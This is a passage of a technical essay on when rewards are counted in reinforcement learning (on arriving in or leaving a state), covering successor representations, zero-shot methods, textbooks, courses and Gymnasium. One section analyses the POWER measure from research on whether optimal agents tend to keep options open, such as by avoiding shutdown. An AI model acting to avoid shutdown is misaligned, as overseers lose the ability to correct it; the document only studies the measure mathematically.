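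Andrychowicz and colleagues write that after relabelling, at least half of the replayed runs contain a reward other than −1. With the transitions in their pseudocode, that is guaranteed only if the reward tests the next state. In the bit-flipping problem, s_{T−1} never equals s_T, because every move changes a bit. A standard Q-learning network solved this problem for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. This improvement is easier to explain if the program tested the next state, even though the printed formula tests the current one. In the robot tasks, the goal concerns only the object's position, so even a current-state test would give some rewards of 0 whenever the object came to rest before the run ended.

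The strategy that worked best on the robot tasks replaces the goal with four or eight states from later in the same run. When the substitute is the next state, arrival reward marks the action as an immediate success. Departure reward would be 0 on that transition only if the agent had already been at the substitute goal. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) also uses the arrival reading when it describes an agent that misses g, reaches s′ instead, and receives a non-zero reward once s′ becomes the goal.

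Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rewards based on the distance between the object and its target. Let Φ(s) be minus that distance, or minus its square. One version of the reward was Φ(s′), an arrival reward, and the other was the improvement Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The improvement looks like a different objective, but

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracketed term is potential-based shaping, which doesn't affect the best policy in an endless task. The remaining term is the arrival reward scaled to 2% of its size, so in theory the two versions have the same best policy. The agents solved none of the tasks with either version.

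### Counting visits from now or from the next step

When an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends at a goal, the return is a discounted count of visits to the goal. An agent can learn such counts for all states before anyone has chosen a goal. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced this idea as the successor representation, which describes each state by the states that tend to follow it.

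Fix a policy, and let P be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step. The entries of Pᵗ are then the probabilities of moving from one state to another in t steps. The count can include the present moment or begin one step later:

M₀ = I + γP + γ²P² + ... = Σ γᵗPᵗ

M₁ = P + γP² + γ²P³ + ... = Σ γᵗPᵗ⁺¹

The sums run from t = 0, and I is the identity matrix, which records that the agent is now in its current state. Taking γ out of every term of M₀ after the first leaves P + γP² + γ²P³ and so on, which is M₁. Therefore

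M₀ = I + γM₁.

Multiplying M₀ by a list of state rewards gives the departure values, and multiplying M₁ by the same list gives the arrival values. The relation between M₀ and M₁ is therefore the earlier relation between the two values, before any rewards are chosen.

In the corridor, with D as an absorbing state, γ = 0.9 and a policy of always stepping right, the counts for an agent in A are

| Count | A | B | C | D | Total |
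|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₀, from now | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 7.29 | 10 |
| M₁, from the next step | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 10 |

Both rows add up to 1/(1 − γ), because the agent is in exactly one state at each step. If the run stops at D, the entries for D shrink to 0.729 and 0.81. M₀ still includes the single visit to D, although the agent takes no action there. With the corridor's original rewards, M₀ therefore gives 4.58, the return of departure reward with final payment. A count of state-action pairs would leave D out and give the return of plain departure reward.

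A visit count that includes the current state can still be used with arrival reward. In reading notes on *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan's matrix is I + Q + Q² + …, where Q contains transition probabilities and there is no discounting. The I term counts the current state. In the notes, this matrix is multiplied by each state's expected reward for moving straight into an absorbing state, which is an arrival reward averaged over the next state. An agent in A counts one visit each to A, B and C. Only C leads directly to D, so if D's 10 is the only reward, the value of A is 1 × 10. In general, M₀(Pr) = M₁r, where Pr is the averaged rewards, because M₀P = M₁.

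*The Successor Representation and Temporal Context* (Gershman, Moore and colleagues, 2012) defines the successor representation as M₁ and pairs it with the reward received on entering a state. The paper is about a model of human memory in which each word on a list becomes associated with a fading trace of the words before it, and people later use these associations to recall the list. It shows that the rule for learning these associations matches a standard algorithm for learning M₁ if every word occurs once and the trace fades at a suitable rate. M₁ counts visits from the next step, which matters here because the model links a new word to the context that was present just before it. Counting from the current step would also link each word to itself.

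#### What an action brings about

The difference is clearest when the count depends on an action as well as a state. An agent in s wants to know which action makes visits to g more likely. Under M₀, the entry for s begins with 1 whichever action the agent takes. That 1 makes up a share 1 − γ of the whole count (10% at γ = 0.9, half at γ = 0.5) but doesn't help the agent choose an action. M₁ starts with the probabilities of the next state, which is the first thing the action can influence.

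The argument changes if we count state-action pairs. The agent chooses its current action, so a count that starts at the current step does depend on that choice. This count suits a reward r(s, a) for taking that action.

### A changed convention in forward-backward learning

Zero-shot reinforcement learning uses visit counts in this way. The agent first learns from transitions without rewards, then has to act well for a reward specified later, without further training. Touati and Ollivier (2021) proposed forward-backward representations for this purpose in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*. One network, F, maps a state, an action and a task description to a list of numbers. Another, B, maps a possible destination to a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that the dot product of the two lists, FᵀB, approximates the discounted visit count for the destination,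 relative to how often the destination occurs in the data. Combining B with a reward function gives the task description, and the agent then picks the action with the highest estimated value.

In the 2021 version, the count covers state-action pairs and starts with the present pair, so the first term in its equation is an indicator that is 1 if the destination is the agent's current pair. This suits a reward of the form r(s, a). Touati and Ollivier also allow B to use only part of the information. In their version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the destination is the agent's position on the screen. The present position is the same for every available action, so counting it can't help the agent choose.

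Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, changed both parts of the convention. Their reward is r(s_{t+1}), their destinations are states without actions, and their count starts at the next state:

M = P + γP_πM,

where P gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action, and P_π combines a transition with the policy's next action. They say outright that the training formula differs from the 2021 one for this reason. The earlier formula contains a term that raises the score of the present pair as its own destination, F(s_t, a_t)ᵀB(s_t, a_t). The later one instead raises the score of the state that the action led to, F(s_t, a_t)ᵀB(s_{t+1}).

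Whether the counts start at the present state (M₀) or the next one (M₁) also affects how well a short list of numbers can represent them. For a fixed policy and finitely many states, M₀ is the inverse of I − γP, so it has full rank, and FᵀB can match it exactly only if the lists are at least as long as the number of states. M₁ is P times M₀, so it has the same rank as P. If every state leads to the same random distribution of next states, M₁ needs only one number per state, whereas M₀ still needs as many as there are states. In a continuous space, counting the present state puts positive weight on a single point, which a smooth density can't represent. Touati and Ollivier's 2021 algorithm avoids using the indicator directly as a reward because it would vanish in a continuous space.

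#### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use both conventions. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts the discounted time spent in each future state s_{t+1}, as Touati and colleagues did in 2022. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts the count at s₀ and multiplies it by r to get a state's value. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) also includes the present, counting state-action pairs as in the original forward-backward paper, so its equation correctly starts with I.

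*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) combines both versions. It defines the count with s_t, which is M₀, but then states that the count satisfies M = P + γP_πM, whose solution is M₁. Its training formula also follows the 2022 version, with B(s_{t+1}). For a reward r(s), a reader who programs the definition will therefore get departure values, while one who programs the training formula will get arrival values.

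The same paper describes successor features, a related method that adds up numerical features of the states the agent visits. Its definition, equation and training formula all use the current state's features. The two methods therefore count the same task reward at different times, even though the paper writes both in a common notation. In an endless task, this difference doesn't favour either method's best policy, but their raw values can't be compared without conversion.

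The paper's main proposal is to choose training tasks from recorded behaviour instead of at random. The method adds up the discounted features along a segment of a recorded run and uses the direction of the sum as the task. The sum includes the segment's first state at full weight. Counting only the states the agent enters would leave that state out, which could give a noticeably different task when the segment is short. Where the count starts therefore affects which rewards the agent trains on, so the equivalence for a fixed reward doesn't apply.

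### Goal-reaching as a probability

In a continuous space, an agent almost never hits an exact target, so a reward for exact arrival is 0 in practice. *C-Learning* replaces this reward with a density, which measures how concentrated the agent's future positions are around the target. The method trains a classifier to distinguish states that followed a given state and action from states drawn at random, then converts the classifier's outputs into the density.

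Eysenbach and colleagues give three versions of the weights on future states. At γ = 0.9, they are

| Part of the paper | Present | 1 step ahead | 2 steps ahead | Total over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 0 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.9 |
| Recursive equation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Sampling from recorded runs | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 1 |

In the notation above, the definition is γ(1 − γ)M₁, the recursive equation is (1 − γ)M₁ and the sampling formula is (1 − γ)M₀. The definition's weights add up to γ, not to 1 as the paper says. Dividing by γ corrects this and gives the recursive equation, without changing which action is best. The sampling formula differs in that it returns the current state as a "future" state one time in ten. The main algorithm, which learns from data collected by other policies, uses the recursive equation and so starts at the next state.

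A later method drops the recursion and trains directly on pairs of states from the same run. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward for goal g as

r_g(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the probability that the next state is g.

This is an arrival reward averaged over the next state. An agent that stays at the goal receives it at every step, and the factor 1 − γ limits the return, (1 − γ)M₁, to at most 1. The paper states that this return equals the discounted probability of being at g, but its formula for that probability starts at t = 0, which gives (1 − γ)M₀. For an agent that reaches the goal at step 3 and stays there, with γ = 0.9, the reward formula gives 0.81 and the probability formula gives 0.729.

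A footnote adds the probability of starting at the goal to the reward for the initial step. This restores the missing visit at the start, but later visits still have the wrong weight. The corrected returns sum to 1 + (1 − γ) over all possible goals, or 1.1 at γ = 0.9, but probabilities should sum to 1. Either of two small changes would make the statement exact. One is to multiply the arrival part of the reward by γ and keep the footnote, which gives M₀'s weights. The other is to start the probability formula at the next state and drop the footnote. The second fits the paper's purpose better, since the agent uses these values to choose actions. The error doesn't affect that choice, because both formulas rank the actions in the same order.

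### Removing the present from a measure of power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) deal with the same present-moment term when comparing states instead of actions. They study whether agents with many different goals would tend to keep their options open, for example by avoiding shutdown, so they need to measure how much a state lets an agent achieve, averaged over a range of reward functions R. An obvious candidate is the average of V*(s), the value of s under the best policy for each R. Their V* counts visits from t = 0, so it is a departure value.

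Turner and colleagues object that this average rewards the agent for its presence in s, over which it has no control. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. They define

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

All their tasks are endless, even those with what they call terminal states, because such a state leads to itself and keeps paying its reward. The relation between the two timings therefore holds for every policy, including the best one: V*(s) = R(s) + γV*_A(s), where V*_A is the best arrival value. Subtracting R(s) and dividing by γ leaves V*_A(s), and so

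POWER(s) = (1 − γ) × the average of V*_A(s).

The remaining factor makes the weights on future states add up to 1. POWER is thus the average reward the agent can get from the next step onwards, with nearer steps weighted more heavily.

Their example draws each state's reward independently from the range 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. It compares three states: a dead end, a state where the agent can stay or visit a neighbour that sends it straight back, and a state where it can stay or move to a neighbour and stay there. Turner and colleagues' formulas give these numbers:

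| State | Average V*, γ = 0.1 | POWER, γ = 0.1 | Average V*, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0.556 | 0.500 | 5.000 | 0.500 |
| Neighbour sends the agent back | 0.572 | 0.652 | 5.789 | 0.588 |
| Agent can stay at either | 0.574 | 0.667 | 6.500 | 0.667 |

At γ = 0.1, the present reward, 0.5 on average, makes up most of V*, so the differences between the states are hard to see in V* but clear in POWER. The last state has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ, because that is the average of the higher of two random rewards. The middle state has a lower POWER because the agent can collect a better neighbour's reward only every other step.

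The ranking is the same in every column because all states have the same average reward here. Other distributions can reverse it. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the reward function is known. State x has reward 1 and leads to an absorbing state with reward 0, while state y has reward 0 and leads to an absorbing state with reward 0.5. The departure values are 1 for x and 0.5 for y, but POWER is 0 for x and 0.5 for y. Timing can therefore change which of two states ranks higher, because their present rewards differ, even in an endless task where it can't change the best action.

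## What textbooks and courses do

In all the main textbooks, the first reward of a run has weight 1. They differ in what the agent does to earn that reward and in how they treat the reward of the last state. Some authors explain their choice, but most only give a formula. A student who moves from one book to another can therefore get different values for the same grid without making a mistake.

### Lump sums, yields and scrap values

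Much of the theory goes back to *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (Howard, 1960). In Howard's model, a system receives a reward each time it makes a transition from one state to another. *Markov-Renewal Programming*, a technical report that builds on this model, describes the rewards as obtained "upon leaving the present state".

*Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures* (Howard, 1964) states exactly when rewards are earned. The system stays in each state for a random length of time before it moves. While in state i, it earns a yield y_i per unit of time. When it moves from i to j, it earns a lump sum r_ij, "paid when the transition occurs". If time runs out while the system is in state i, it also earns a terminal reward, which Howard thinks may be extremely important in problems with a scrap value.

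Suppose that every stay lasts exactly one unit of time and that n units remain. With p_ij for the probability of moving from i to j, Howard's equation becomes

v_i(n) = y_i + Σ p_ij [r_ij + v_j(n − 1)],

where the sum runs over j and v_j(0) is the terminal reward. A modeller can express all three payment rules in this form. Arrival reward sets r_ij to the number on state j, and departure reward sets y_i to the number on state i. Departure reward with final payment also sets v_i(0) to the number on state i. For the corridor's three moves, without discounting, the last of these gives −3 + 10 = 7 and arrival reward gives −2 + 10 = 8.

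Howard also distinguishes "real" transitions, which change the state, from "virtual" ones, which lead back to the same state. Whether virtual transitions count depends on the application. A model can ignore them if the state is the number of working machines, because a virtual transition would require a breakdown and a repair at the same moment. If the state is the last brand a customer bought, a virtual transition is a repeat purchase, which matters a great deal to the seller. A lump sum given only for real transitions into a state is the crossing prize from the corridor. If it is also given for virtual transitions, it is an arrival reward.

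When a lump sum falls makes no difference to the gain, the average reward per unit of time, which is the quantity Howard optimises. One of his examples is a shop that orders Q items whenever it sells its last one. Write K for the cost of an order, h for the cost of keeping one item in stock for one unit of time, and λ for the average number of sales per unit of time. The average cost is then

λK/Q + h(Q + 1)/2.

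Howard charges K on the transition from one item to Q items. Charging K for leaving the state "one item", or for arriving in the state "Q items", would give the same average, because each happens once per order.

With discounting, it can matter whether a lump-sum reward comes at the start or the end of a step. At the end, it is worth γ times as much. If the run has no other rewards, this multiplies every return by γ and doesn't change the best policy. But a terminal reward comes at the end of the last step in either case, so the timing of the other rewards can change which policy is best. In the earlier choice, a prize of 7.1 is one move away and a prize of 10 is two moves away, with a reward of −2 per move and γ = 0.9. If the prizes are terminal rewards, the near prize is better, by 4.39 to 4.30, when the −2 comes at the start of each step, but the far prize is better, by 4.68 to 4.59, when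 it comes at the end.

Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* specifies when the reward arrives. Once a day, say, the decision maker observes the state s and chooses an action a. This brings an immediate income i(s, a), and the system moves to a new state. One unit of income n days in the future is worth βⁿ, so today's income has weight 1.

Puterman and Chan draw a timeline with the reward after the transition and before the next decision. Their model uses a single total for each period, so if the periods are weeks, a modeller who wants to discount Friday's costs more than Monday's has to do so before entering the week's total. They write the reward as r(s, a, j), where j is the next state, or as r(s, a), whichever describes the application better.

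Textbooks and courses omit the terminal reward, or scrap value, from models with an infinite horizon. In these models, a process that stops at a random time ends in a state where the only action is "do nothing", so any final reward must come on the transition into that state.

Control theorists usually minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. In *Dynamic Programming and Optimal Control*, Bertsekas writes the total for N stages as the sum of the stage costs g_k(x_k, u_k, w_k) and a terminal cost g_N(x_N). Here x is the state, u is the control (the action) and w is a random disturbance. Since these three determine the next state, a stage cost can depend on that state too. If the last stage cost already includes a cost for the final state, the modeller has to leave it out of g_N, or the total will count it twice.

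### Rewards that depend on both ends of a move

Sutton and Barto describe an environment with a single function, p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the agent takes action a in state s. This function can represent reward on entering a state or on leaving one, because the reward can depend on the state the agent leaves, the action and the state it enters.

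The reward for their recycling robot has to depend on the state, the action and the next state. The robot collects empty cans in an office, and its state is its battery charge, high or low. If it searches for cans on a low battery, the battery may run out. Someone then has to rescue and recharge it, so the next state is "high" and the reward is −3. If the robot chooses to recharge instead, the next state is also "high", but the reward is 0. Searching on a high battery can leave the charge high too, and then the reward is the expected number of cans. An arrival reward can't describe this, because it would have to give "high" three different numbers. A departure reward can't either, because a robot that leaves "low" can earn −3, 0 or the expected number of cans.

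Sutton and Barto give no reason for preferring reward on arrival to reward on departure, since their argument for the label R_{t+1} concerns only notation. In their chess example, a program has to attach the +1 for winning and the −1 for losing to the last move, because all episodes end in the same terminal state. They allow this because the next episode starts the same way however the last one finished. The example still sounds like a reward on states, since it assigns rewards to winning, losing, drawing and "all nonterminal positions".

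*Decision Processes*, by Poole and Mackworth, uses both timings in one section. They define the reward as R(s, a, s′) and reward a goal when the agent enters a stopping state. Soon after, they describe a 10×10 grid with four special squares, worth +10, +3, −5 and −10. The agent receives a square's reward when it takes its next action there, not when it arrives. On the +10 and +3 squares, that action also sends the agent to a random corner of the grid, where it continues.

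Poole and Mackworth don't explain the change. It doesn't affect the best policy, because the grid task never ends, but it does affect the values. If every move succeeded, the +10 square's reward would be worth 10γ to an agent one move away, whereas a +10 for entering would be worth 10. A reader who has just learned the stopping-state convention could easily program the reward for entering instead.

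They do explain why the grid needs a reward that depends on both the starting and final squares. The agent loses 1 when it bumps into the outer wall, which leaves it in the same square. Since moves go in the wrong direction 30% of the time, the starting square and the action don't reveal whether this happened, and neither do the final square and the action.

Sutton and Barto's grid with special cells, described earlier, is similar but has no slips. In *Gridworld*, an online simulation of it, any action taken in one special cell earns 10, any action taken in another earns 5, and a move off the edge earns −1. The cell and the action fully determine the reward, so R(s, a) is enough.

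The third edition of Poole and Mackworth's book uses R(s, a) for the reward in its section *Reinforcement Learning Problem*. In one example, a game on 25 squares, the agent earns 10 when it lands on a prize, which then disappears. A function of the next state alone can't express this reward, although it sounds like an arrival reward. The state records the agent's position, whether it is damaged and where the prize is. After the agent takes a prize, it is in a corner and there is no prize on the board. An agent that walks into the same corner when there was no prize can end up in the same state, with no reward. The reward therefore depends on the states both before and after the move. Because moves sometimes go astray, R(s, a) has to be an average over the possible next states.

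### Texts without a last state

The University of Alberta's *Theoretical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem of the last reward by making every run infinitely long. It uses the unusual notation r_a(s) for the reward so that a policy π can later replace a, giving r_π. It justifies discounting because it keeps the mathematics simple and elegant, while noting that it may not capture what matters in a real decision problem. It gives no reason for leaving s′ out of the reward, though averaging over s′ would remove it anyway.

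The notes assume "without loss of generality" that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is safe only because the runs never end. To bring the corridor's rewards into this range, a designer can add 1 to each and divide by 11, giving 0 for A, B and C and 1 for D. This can't change the best policy in an endless task, but it can if the episode ends at D and the agent receives plain departure rewards. With the original numbers, stepping right returns −2.71 and waiting forever returns −10. With the new ones, both return 0, so the agent has no reason to move.

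The table below lists the conventions of these texts. E stands for the average over what happens next, and each equation gives the value of a state when the agent follows its policy. The first reward has weight 1 in every row. Howard's equation is for steps of equal length, and his rewards can also depend on the decision.

| Text | What the reward depends on | First reward is for | Last state | Bellman equation |
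|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | s and s′, plus a yield for s | staying in s₀ and moving on | separate terminal reward | V_n(s) = y(s) + E[r(s, s′) + V_{n−1}(s′)] |
| Blackwell | s and a | acting in s₀ | none | V(s) = i(s, a) + βE[V(s′)] |
| Puterman and Chan | s, a and sometimes s′ | the first period | terminal reward r_N(s), finite horizon only | V_n(s) = E[r_n(s, a, s′) + λV_{n+1}(s′)] |
| Bertsekas | x, u and w | the first stage (a cost) | terminal cost g_N(x) | J_k(x) = E[g_k(x, u, w) + J_{k+1}(x′)] |
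| Sutton and Barto | s, a and s′ | the first transition | value 0, reward on the last transition | V(s) = E[R + γV(s′)] |
| Poole and Mackworth | s, a and s′ | the first transition | value 0, reward for entering | V(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] |
| University of Alberta | s and a | acting in s₀ | none | V(s) = r_a(s) + γE[V(s′)] |

In the rows with a separate terminal reward or cost, that amount is the value at the final time point, and the recursion works backwards from it.

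### The square next to the goal

Two popular courses use grids in which the reward for reaching a goal comes one step after the agent enters it. The courses implement this delay differently, and each version confuses some students.

Andrew Ng, a co-author of the 1999 theorem on reward shaping, teaches an online machine learning course that includes an example with six states in a row, numbered from left to right. State 1 has a reward of 100, state 6 has 40, and the others have 0. The agent moves left or right and stops at either end, and γ is 0.5. The value of any action in an end state is that state's own reward, so state 1 is worth 100. State 2 is worth 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.

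Berkeley's introductory AI course, CS 188, gives the reward for an extra action instead. In the homework exercise *Challenge Q10 HW5* (2022), the agent earns nothing for walking onto a square with a number in a double box. The only action on such a square is "exit", which earns the number and takes the agent to a terminal state where it can earn no more.

If Ng's two end states worked this way, the values would be as follows.

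| Rule | State 2 | State 1 | State 5 | State 6 | State after the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival reward | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 | no such state |
| Exit action, as at Berkeley | 50 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Ng's course | 50 | 100 | 20 | 40 | no such state |

The exit action and Ng's rule give the same values. Both are versions of departure reward with final payment, and both discount the reward by one more factor of γ than arrival reward does. At γ = 0.9, state 2 would be worth 90 under either and 100 under arrival reward.

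The extra discount factor comes from the step between reaching the square and collecting the reward; the exit action adds no delay. A dynamic programming text from QuantEcon, a project that publishes teaching material for economists, includes a similar action that doesn't require a move beforehand. In each period, a manager decides whether to keep a firm or sell it. Keeping it brings a profit π(x) plus the discounted value of the firm in the next period. Selling it brings s at once and ends the process, so the manager's total from selling is exactly s. An agent already standing on Berkeley's square likewise receives the full reward by exiting.

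The two courses require different terminal values in a program. With an exit action, the usual terminal value of 0 is correct, because the terminal state comes after the goal and has no reward. In Ng's version, the goal is the terminal state, so the program has to set its value to 100 or 40.

#### What the exit action changes

In the UC Berkeley homework, the agent starts in S and moves to A, and from A it can go to a square marked 1 or a square marked 10. The homework uses a separate exit action but gives no reason for it. Because γ = 1, the extra step doesn't affect the values, and both S and A have a value of 10.

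Even at γ = 1, the exit action slows learning. In the homework, a Q-learner processes a record of two runs, updating its estimates after each move. Both runs go through S and A, then one reaches the 1 and the other reaches the 10. All estimates start at 0. After one pass through the record, only the estimates for the two exit actions have changed, because the learner updated every other estimate while the estimates for the next state were still 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the exit estimates are 0.5 and 5.

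Without the exit actions, the learner gets the 1 and the 10 on arrival. After one pass, the estimates for the two moves out of A are 0.5 and 5. The estimate for S is already 0.25, because the second run starts after the learner has seen the 1. With exit actions, the estimate for S stays at 0 until the second pass. The estimates end up at the right values in both cases.

An exit action also takes a time step. If an agent has three steps and starts three moves from the goal, it can reach the goal but has no step left to exit and collect the reward. If the reward came on arrival, the agent would collect it on its last move.

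In *Exam Prep 9* (2024), a later exercise from the same course, the agent can exit from any square or walk across a numbered square without collecting anything. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent is on a square marked 5, next to one marked 10. It can exit for 5, or move on and exit for 10, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 after discounting. If it received the numbers on arrival instead, and the run continued, it would already have the 5 and could add the 10. Because the exit reward depends on the action as well as the state, no arrival reward r(s′) can replace it unless the designer changes the states.

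#### Why Ng's end states confuse students

abdou_brk, in *State action value function for terminal states*, asked about this on the course's forum. The course defines the value of an action as what the agent gets by taking that action once and then behaving optimally. On that definition, abdou_brk worked out that going left from state 6 should be worth 40 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 40 = 50, since the agent could step out and come back. The course gives 40.

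A mentor named Raymond replied that if the agent could leave state 6 once, it could do so repeatedly. (Repeating the trip forever would be worth 40/(1 − 0.25), or about 53.3.) But the journey ends at state 6, so the agent can't move left. The student concluded that end states are an exception to the definition and stop the recursion. The course still lists values for going left and right from an end state, although the agent can do neither.

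Another student, BikerS, noticed that other texts give a different value for going right from state 2 and then turning back to the 100. The course starts with the reward of state 2:

0 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.125 × 100 = 12.5.

BikerS expected the sum to start with the reward of state 3, the state that the action leads to:

0 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25.

These are the departure value, with the final reward included, and the arrival value. They fit the relation between the two timings, since 0 + 0.5 × 25 = 12.5.

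Raymond pointed out that the lecture describes each number only as the reward "at" a state, which leaves open whether the agent receives it on entering or leaving. He suggested reading it as the reward for taking any action from that state, which would match other texts. This reading works for states 2 to 5 but not for states 1 and 6, where the agent takes no action, so the 100 and the 40 have to be final rewards.

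BikerS concluded that any definition works as long as a program uses it consistently, and compared the change to taking one power of γ off every reward. Raymond objected that a consistent definition can still leave out a useful reward. He was less worried about the reward of the starting state, because the agent's actions don't cause it. His objection applies to the course's own example, where plain departure reward is consistent but would leave out the 100 and the 40, so going left and going right would both be worth 0 from every state between those two rewards.

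## What software libraries do

A designer often supplies only the rewards and lets a library calculate the returns. Some libraries fix the timing of a state's reward in their code, while others leave it to whoever writes the task. The user usually has to work out the timing from a formula, a loop or a default setting.

### What Gymnasium leaves to the task's author

Gymnasium, the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym, is a Python library that connects learning programs to the tasks they learn, called environments. A learning program passes an action to the function `step()` and gets back the next observation and a reward. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) writes this reward as R(s, a, s′), so an environment can calculate it from the state before the action, the state after it, or both.

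`step()` returns the reward together with the next observation, which means only that both come from the same transition, not that the reward is for arriving. Farama Foundation's *Env*, the reference page for the interface, describes it as the reward for taking the action. Code for the corridor gives arrival reward if it moves the agent before looking up the number on its cell, and departure reward if it looks up the number first. In the departure version, the last call to `step()` returns the observation D with C's reward of −1, and the goal's 10 is never returned.

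The Fetch tasks in Gymnasium-Robotics, a companion collection of simulated robots, use arrival reward. In these tasks, an arm must bring its gripper or an object to a target. After each move, the environment measures the distance between the new position and the target. The sparse reward is −1 if the distance is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the dense reward is minus the distance. The sparse reward is the formula with s′ from the robot experiments in *Hindsight Experience Replay*.

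The Fetch reward function takes the achieved position and the target as arguments, so a program can call it again with a substitute goal. The program has to pass in the position observed after the move, because using the position from before the move would bring back the relabelling problem described earlier.

### CartPole's two rewards

In CartPole, one of Gymnasium's built-in tasks, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The episode terminates when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre. In the current version, v1, a time limit stops the episode after 500 steps. According to Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, every step earns +1 by default, including the step on which the pole falls. Gymnasium 1.0.0a2 introduced an option, `sutton_barto_reward`, that instead gives −1 on the step on which the pole falls and 0 on all others.

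The default setting uses a departure reward of 1 for every upright state. The pole is still up when the agent takes its last action, so that action also earns 1, whereas it would earn 0 with an arrival reward. The optional setting uses an arrival reward of −1 for fallen states and 0 for upright ones. If the −1 came on departure, the agent would never receive it, because it takes no action after the pole falls.

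For a fall at step T, the two returns are

- default: 1 + γ + ... + γᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)
- option: −γᵀ⁻¹.

If we ignore the time limit, policies rank the same under both rewards for any fixed γ strictly between 0 and 1, because the default return equals 1/(1 − γ) plus γ/(1 − γ) times the other return.

At γ = 1 the agreement breaks down:

| Fall at step | Default, γ = 0.99 | Option, γ = 0.99 | Default, γ = 1 | Option, γ = 1 |
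|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.56 | −0.914 | 10 | −1 |
| 100 | 63.40 | −0.370 | 100 | −1 |
| 499 | 99.34 | −0.007 | 499 | −1 |

The default return is then the number of steps, while the option gives −1 for any fall, however late. Under the option, a late fall is better than an early one only with discounting. Without discounting or a time limit, an agent that is certain to fall eventually would have no reason to postpone the fall.

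With the limit of 500 steps and γ = 1, the option's expected return is minus the probability of falling before time runs out. Compare a policy that always falls at step 499 with one that falls at step 10 half the time and otherwise lasts all 500 steps. The first has the higher expected return under the default reward (499 versus 255), but the second has the higher return under the option (−0.5 versus −1). At γ = 0.99, the first policy is better under both rewards. The score that counts as solving the task is 475 with the default reward and 0 with the option, and an agent can average 0 only if it never falls.

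### Terminated or truncated

When CartPole stops after 500 steps, the pole is still up and the agent could have continued. Gymnasium calls this truncation, and uses "termination" for endings that depend on the state the agent has reached. `step()` returns a separate flag for each. After termination, a learning program sets the value of the next state to 0. After truncation, it bootstraps, meaning it uses its own estimate of that value, as it does on any other step.

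OpenAI Gym used to return a single flag, `done`, whether an episode reached a terminal state or was cut off by a time limit. It gave the reason in a separate field, which many programs didn't check. When the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022, only one handled time limits correctly. Gym 0.26 therefore replaced `done` with two flags, and Gymnasium has kept them. The developers rejected alternatives that would have let old programs keep running, because those programs would have kept treating both cases the same without any error message.

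In CartPole, treating the time limit as termination can cause a large error. With γ = 0.99 and the default reward, a state has a value of 100 for an agent that never falls. The correct target for step 500 is therefore 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but a program that makes this mistake uses 1. Under `sutton_barto_reward`, the correct target for the same agent is 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0, and the faulty program also uses 0.

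#### The last state's reward at a time limit

Whether an ending counts as termination or truncation also determines whether the last state's departure reward is counted. The departure value of a state includes that state's own reward, so a program that bootstraps from the last state recovers it. One example is the corridor where C carries a reward of 2, the other cells carry 0 and the task never ends. At γ = 0.9, staying in C is worth 20 under either timing. If the time limit stops a run just as the agent steps from B into C, the targets for that step are as follows.

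| Reward | Treated as truncation | Treated as termination |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 | 2 |
| Departure | 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0 |

The 18 includes C's first payment of 2, weighted by 0.9. Treating the ending as termination removes that payment and all later ones. With arrival reward, the first 2 is kept whether or not the ending is treated as termination.

This recovery depends on a good estimate for C. A simple table learner updates that estimate only on transitions that start in C. If the time limit stopped every run on arrival in C, the estimate would stay at its initial value, and under departure reward the 2 would never appear in the data. Bootstrapping also doesn't correct a run's reported score if the program just adds up the rewards it received. That sum omits the last state's departure reward whichever flag `step()` returns.

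Some time limits are part of the task, and these count as termination. The Farama Foundation recommends including the remaining time in the observation in such tasks, since the best action may depend on it. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the agent can cross it even if it would crash moments later. If the finish line truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer. When reward is delivered on leaving a state, termination at the finish line also drops any reward attached to the state in which the agent crosses it.

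In TF-Agents, a reinforcement learning library from Google, each step instead returns a discount, which a TensorFlow tutorial explains is the weight of the next reward relative to the current one. A discount of 0 signals termination, as in White's scheme, while a time limit leaves the discount positive. The Farama Foundation considered this design for Gym but rejected it, partly because it wanted environments to be independent of the solution method, and discounting is part of that method.

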